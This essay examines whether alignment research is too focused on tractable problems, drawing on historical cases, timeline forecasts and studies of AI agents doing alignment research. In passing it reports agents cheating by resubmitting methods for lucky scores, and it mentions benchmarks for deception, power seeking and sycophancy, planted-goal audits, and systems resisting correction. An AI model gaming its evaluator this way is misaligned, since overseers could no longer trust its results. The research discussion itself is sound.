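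His main exercise is a game in which someone proposes a design for a safe and useful AI, and then they or someone else works out why it can't succeed. He thinks beginners should play it five or ten times as often as they otherwise would. He wants them to use complete designs, because a person who studies one component can always leave the hard part to another component. When a design fails, they should draw the most general conclusion they can and then try to refute that too.

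Watson and Crick worked in much this way, and their wrong models of DNA failed within days or weeks. But Franklin and Donohue refuted those models with facts that Watson and Crick did not know. A researcher who proposes and criticizes models alone will find only the faults they already know how to look for.

### Replies from the rest of the field

Wentworth does not try to prove his first premise. He writes that a proper case would run to hundreds of pages, and refers readers to earlier essays. People familiar with the field describe it in opposite ways, perhaps because they know different researchers. One commenter had met between 100 and 200 people in AI safety over two years and thought the vast majority did comfortable work. Another thought that about 90 per cent of the alignment researchers they knew were doing work that looked good for the main problem.

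Carol's story can't show whether alignment research is too concentrated on easy problems, because in it, every defence of easier work counts as an excuse. It would also fit a theorist who avoids finding out whether an idea works on a real network. One reviewer dismissed this part of *The Field of AI Alignment* as "armchair psychologizing".

Another reviewer thought that much of what Wentworth calls streetlighting is "correct prioritization by tractability". Medawar and Hamming would have agreed. If one problem is ten times as important as another but progress on it is a hundred times less likely, the less important problem is the better choice. But this holds only if a solution to the easier problem is worth something, which in alignment usually means that it transfers to more capable systems. Winograd's table of blocks was a tractable problem, but his results didn't transfer beyond it.

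Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, pointed out in the comments that most work in many fields is poor, often predictably, while a few people do good work anyway. He gave the example of research on AI capabilities, where he estimated that at least 90 per cent of NeurIPS papers contributed nothing to general AI, yet AI advanced alarmingly fast. Wentworth agreed about the quantity of weak work but answered that in alignment it is also the most admired. Gao replied that capabilities research had the same problem. Many academics disliked the language model GPT-2, and the paper showing that models improve predictably with size went almost unnoticed at first.

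When GPT-2 wrote a passable story about unicorns in 2019, nobody could tell whether it was an early step towards general intelligence or an amusing toy. Gao thinks interpretability is in a similar position. However, his comparison uses a toy that turned out to matter, and SHRDLU also impressed people but did not lead to general intelligence. Still, Wentworth largely agreed with Gao about interpretability, saying it would plausibly be on track to handle the core problems if the field had about ten times as long as it seemed to have. He was much harsher about other work that Gao defended, including debate and experiments that deliberately produce deceptive models. Another critic of the mainstream thought the field as it stood in 2024 would eventually solve the real problems by working outwards from the easy ones, but only after a very long time.

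In interpretability, at least, the dispute is more about whether work on easy problems will lead to hard ones in time than about whether it can do so at all.

### Widrow and Delbrück as test cases

Neural network research in the 1960s fits Wentworth's account of selection well. Like Wentworth's Alice, Widrow looked for a way to train two layers, rightly concluded that he was getting nowhere, and moved on to filters. The chess programmers, like Bob, had better results to show every year. Each decision was reasonable, but together they left almost nobody working on the method that later mattered most.

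The same case counts against his remedy of recruiting more skilled researchers. Widrow and Rosenblatt did not lack mathematical skill, and Minsky, who had plenty, used it to argue that work on multilayer networks would be fruitless. A few modest grants to people willing to stay in the field would have done more good than higher recruiting standards.

Delbrück behaved like Carol. He looked at fruit-fly genetics, could not follow the papers, and switched to phage, which he found simple. This fits Wentworth's description of flinching, but it was a good decision because phage still had to copy its genes. Turning away from a hard problem is a mistake only when the easier one leaves out what made the first one hard. Anyone working on an easier version of Alice's problem can check whether the camera can still be taped over, because a version that assumes the sensors are reliable leaves out the difficulty.

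Neural networks were worth a small grant in 1970 because people could say exactly what was missing, and they can for Alice's problem too. Nobody knows how to train a system to report what it knows when its trainers can't tell whether the report is true. The problem deserves some steady support even if most people who try it give up.

### A problem that rival camps recognise

Wentworth has also advised researchers in a pre-paradigmatic field to spend a lot of effort explaining their concepts and aims, since nobody else shares them yet. Thomas Kwa, another alignment researcher, thinks this misreads Kuhn. In Kuhn's account, a school wins by solving a few problems that its rivals already consider acute, so explanation alone won't create a paradigm. Kwa wants researchers to find out which problems the other camps think are important and use their own methods to solve one. He counts five camps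 in alignment, whose members range from the theorist Nate Soares to the interpretability researcher David Bau.

The historical cases mostly support Kwa. Franklin won over the electricians by explaining the Leyden jar, which all of them had seen. Computer vision researchers who had no interest in neural networks cared about the 2012 ImageNet contest, and most of them switched to neural networks within a few years of losing it. Logical induction, by contrast, solved a problem that few machine-learning researchers were working on, and it won over few of them.

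Kwa's rule is better at predicting which results will persuade people than which will matter. Every camp in early AI agreed that beating the world chess champion would be a great achievement, but Deep Blue's victory revealed very little about thinking. Under the rule, a problem that only one camp recognizes would also have to wait, as electrical repulsion did while most people thought the chaff bounced for mechanical reasons.

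The auditing exercise in which researchers search a model for a planted goal comes close to what Kwa wants. Theorists and experimenters could both enter, using their own methods, and nobody could dispute the answer. But a planted goal may be easier to find than one that arises by itself.

### What a short deadline changes

In November 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published a new estimate of how long the field has. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. They define this roughly as AI good enough that a company would rather keep only its AI researchers than have the world's best human researchers and no AI. Previously, even the most bullish of them gave this only a 50 per cent chance of happening before 2029. They also see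 a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will outdo top experts at virtually everything before 2028.

Lifland and colleagues changed their minds because METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, estimated that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as it used to, with AI responsible for perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration. METR would not be surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times. Lifland and colleagues published quickly and warn that their modelling may contain errors. There is also evidence that today's models still fall short of human staff, as Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models met the standard that the research group Epoch AI expects of its employees on its own work. But a delay of two or three years would still be too short for a research programme that needs ten.

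The choice between theoretical and practical research depends heavily on the deadline. For example, a theoretical programme might need eight years to have a 30 per cent chance of solving the problem, while a practical one might need a year to have a 5 per cent chance.

| | Chance of having 8 years | Chance of having 1 year | Value of theory | Value of practical work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long timelines | 50% | 95% | 15% | 4.75% |
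| Short timelines | 10% | 60% | 3% | 3% |
| Very short timelines | 2% | 40% | 0.6% | 2% |

These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how two people can agree about the merits of both programmes and still choose differently because they expect different deadlines. If interpretability needs ten times as long as the field has, Wentworth must explain why theory would need less. MIRI, which had worked on such theory for longer than almost anyone, decided that the theory would not be ready in time and turned to policy.

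### Ten failures that AI agents can reduce

The example assumes that people do the work at their usual speed. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner tested whether AI agents could do some of it instead. They chose ten failures that public tests already measure, including deception, power seeking and sycophancy (here, giving in to a user's false belief).

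For each failure, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel. Each agent read a shared survey of the literature, proposed a training method, used it to train a small open model for about 30 minutes, and got a score from a separate evaluator. It could also see what the other agents had tried. The agents repeated this cycle for up to 48 hours.

Chen and colleagues scored each method by how much of the gap to a perfect result it closed. If a model scored 40 out of 100 before training and 70 afterwards, the method had closed half the gap. Each failure had three to five tests, and they combined the results with a geometric mean, which is zero if any one test shows no improvement, so an agent could not score well by improving on only one test.

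The agents' best methods reduced all ten failures, including on tests the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger. For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety each spent up to eight hours devising a method. Together they covered seven of the ten failures. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours.

The comparison between the people and the agents was unfair, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The people could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts. The costs are more informative. Each agent cost about $4 an hour to run, so running five for the full 48 hours cost about $960, not counting the computers that trained the models. One researcher cost $1,200 for eight hours.

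Starting the agents from a researcher's idea did not help either. Thirty such runs did no better than thirty in which the agents chose their own direction.

The agents mostly chose similar methods, much as people do. On sycophancy, 98 per cent of their methods were versions of one technique from the dominant literature, and on power seeking, 95 per cent belonged to one family. In two extra runs, the agents could test a method only if another model judged it novel enough. Their winning methods in these runs scored higher for novelty than the human ideas. In open-ended audits, the new method did much better than the usual one on power seeking but worse on sycophancy. Getting agents to try more varied methods this way is far easier than persuading people to risk their careers doing the same.

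About 2.4 per cent of the 1,601 attempts involved cheating, mostly resubmitting an unchanged method to get a lucky score. Chen and colleagues don't expect the results to carry over automatically to research that people find hard to supervise. If nobody has noticed a failure, there is no test for it, and the agents have nothing to improve. Other failures may appear only after a system has worked for days, which makes each attempt slow and expensive.

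### Whether AI can judge what is worth doing

*TastyBench*, an earlier attempt to measure research judgement in language models, distinguishes between choosing a problem and choosing how to study it. Models are getting better at the second. Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, found that the newest models design better studies than those a leading political scientist has published, but mostly fail to pick better questions.

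For alignment, the most direct test comes from *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), which used a model to write proposals for safety experiments. Experienced researchers scored the proposals out of 5 on their own, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and then revised their scores. The final test consists of 92 pairs of proposals, and the task is to pick the one the researchers preferred in each pair. The best model, Claude Fable 5, was right 60 per cent of the time, against an estimated 77 per cent for human researchers.

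With only 92 pairs, 60 per cent means about 55 right answers. Coin tosses would do at least that well about 4 per cent of the time, and since Baig and colleagues tested many models, the best score could be partly luck. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the strongest models on general tests of AI agents. Each model's score has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points either way, so it is hard to tell which model judges best.

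Before discussion, the researchers agreed with one another only about 53 per cent of the time, which is close to chance. Agreement rose to 68 per cent after discussion, counting only judgements that people felt strongly about, and to 77 per cent when Baig and colleagues kept only pairs whose scores differed by at least two points. The models therefore did worse than people on the comparisons that people found clearest. A reader of *TASTE* estimated that the researchers had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and that the model had made little effort too.

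Low agreement is to be expected in a field without a paradigm, and it makes any test of this kind hard to interpret. *IdeaTaste* (2026) gives models the literature up to 2025 and, instead of asking for opinions, checks how closely their proposals match what researchers published in 2026. Across more than 90,000 proposals, the models chose the same tasks and methods as the researchers but rarely the same concrete approaches. Experts who did not know the source of each proposal gave the lowest marks to AI ideas that no human paper shared, so the models do not seem to have found good problems that everyone else had missed. But because the test rewards models for matching the community, a high score would not show that a model could tell when a field was crowded.

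Models also have trouble choosing among their own ideas. In *rTaste*, Kanke (2026) asked six models to propose and rank small experiments on language processing. Other models judged 194 of the 415 proposals sound, valuable and new. But the experiment a model ranked first was not clearly better than the one it had written first.

### Dividing the work between people and agents

If agents can handle the well-measured problems cheaply, people should perhaps take the ones that nobody can yet measure. The 53 per cent suggests that people often aren't good at choosing problems, but the argument holds as long as their advantage over AI is larger there, or their disadvantage smaller, than on work that agents do for $4 an hour.

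One objection to working on ill-defined problems is that they take a long time to solve, so the results may come too late. Under the AI Futures Project's forecast, a physicist who joined the field today might have a year or two before AI could do the whole job better. Someone who accepts that forecast has good reason to work on what will be useful for next year's systems, including ways to check the work of automated researchers.

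AI may also shorten the theoretical work. The optimization problems that AI settled in November 2026 had been open for decades, but people had already stated them exactly. If a theorist could turn "a system that accepts correction" into an equally exact conjecture, AI might prove it in days. That would remove much of the delay from theory, but it wouldn't speed up finding the right definitions. A proof also wouldn't show that the definitions fit the real system. AI would have proved the limit of 20 on comma-less codes very quickly, but cells don't use such a code.

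A sensible job for people, then, is to turn a vague problem into one with a test. Ellis did this for viruses by counting plaques, which took him far less than eight years. In alignment, people could find a failure that nobody measures, build a realistic test for it, and leave agents to search for remedies. Chen and colleagues suggest a similar division of labour. The main danger, which chess programmers ran into, is that the score omits what made the problem interesting. Agents that try 150 methods will find such an omission sooner than people would, so someone has to keep comparing the test with the original problem.

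### Which kinds of concentration look excessive

The evidence is strongest against improving a method's score before anyone has shown that the score matters, as many researchers did with sparse autoencoders in 2024.

Since August 2026 there has also been a good case that too many people devise training methods for failures that already have public tests. Alignment training is probably already the largest part of the field, and agents can now do some of the work, which reduces what another person would add. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours training an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which then scored 65 per cent on an alignment audit. The version that Anthropic released scored 72 per cent, so agents have not replaced all of this work, but the gap is small for 60 hours' work.

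Wentworth's premise about companies is plausible, and even a reviewer who marked his post down agreed that companies have incentives to think alignment is easy. Nobody has measured how much those incentives change what researchers do. The incentives matter most for work that also improves a product. A company would pay for that work anyway, so an alignment researcher who does it adds less than the results suggest.

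It is harder to show that particular problems are neglected. Very few people work on corrigibility, for example, but whether that is too few depends on how likely capable systems are to resist correction, and researchers disagree about that.

The evidence does not support Wentworth's broadest claim, that most of the field is working on the wrong things. Experts in the 2025 survey ranked the main topics in agent foundations low, and Wentworth himself exempts much of interpretability. A funder could still support a few more theorists without accepting his claim. So few people work on agent foundations that another capable person joining them would have hardly any competition and would take almost nothing away from the rest of the field.
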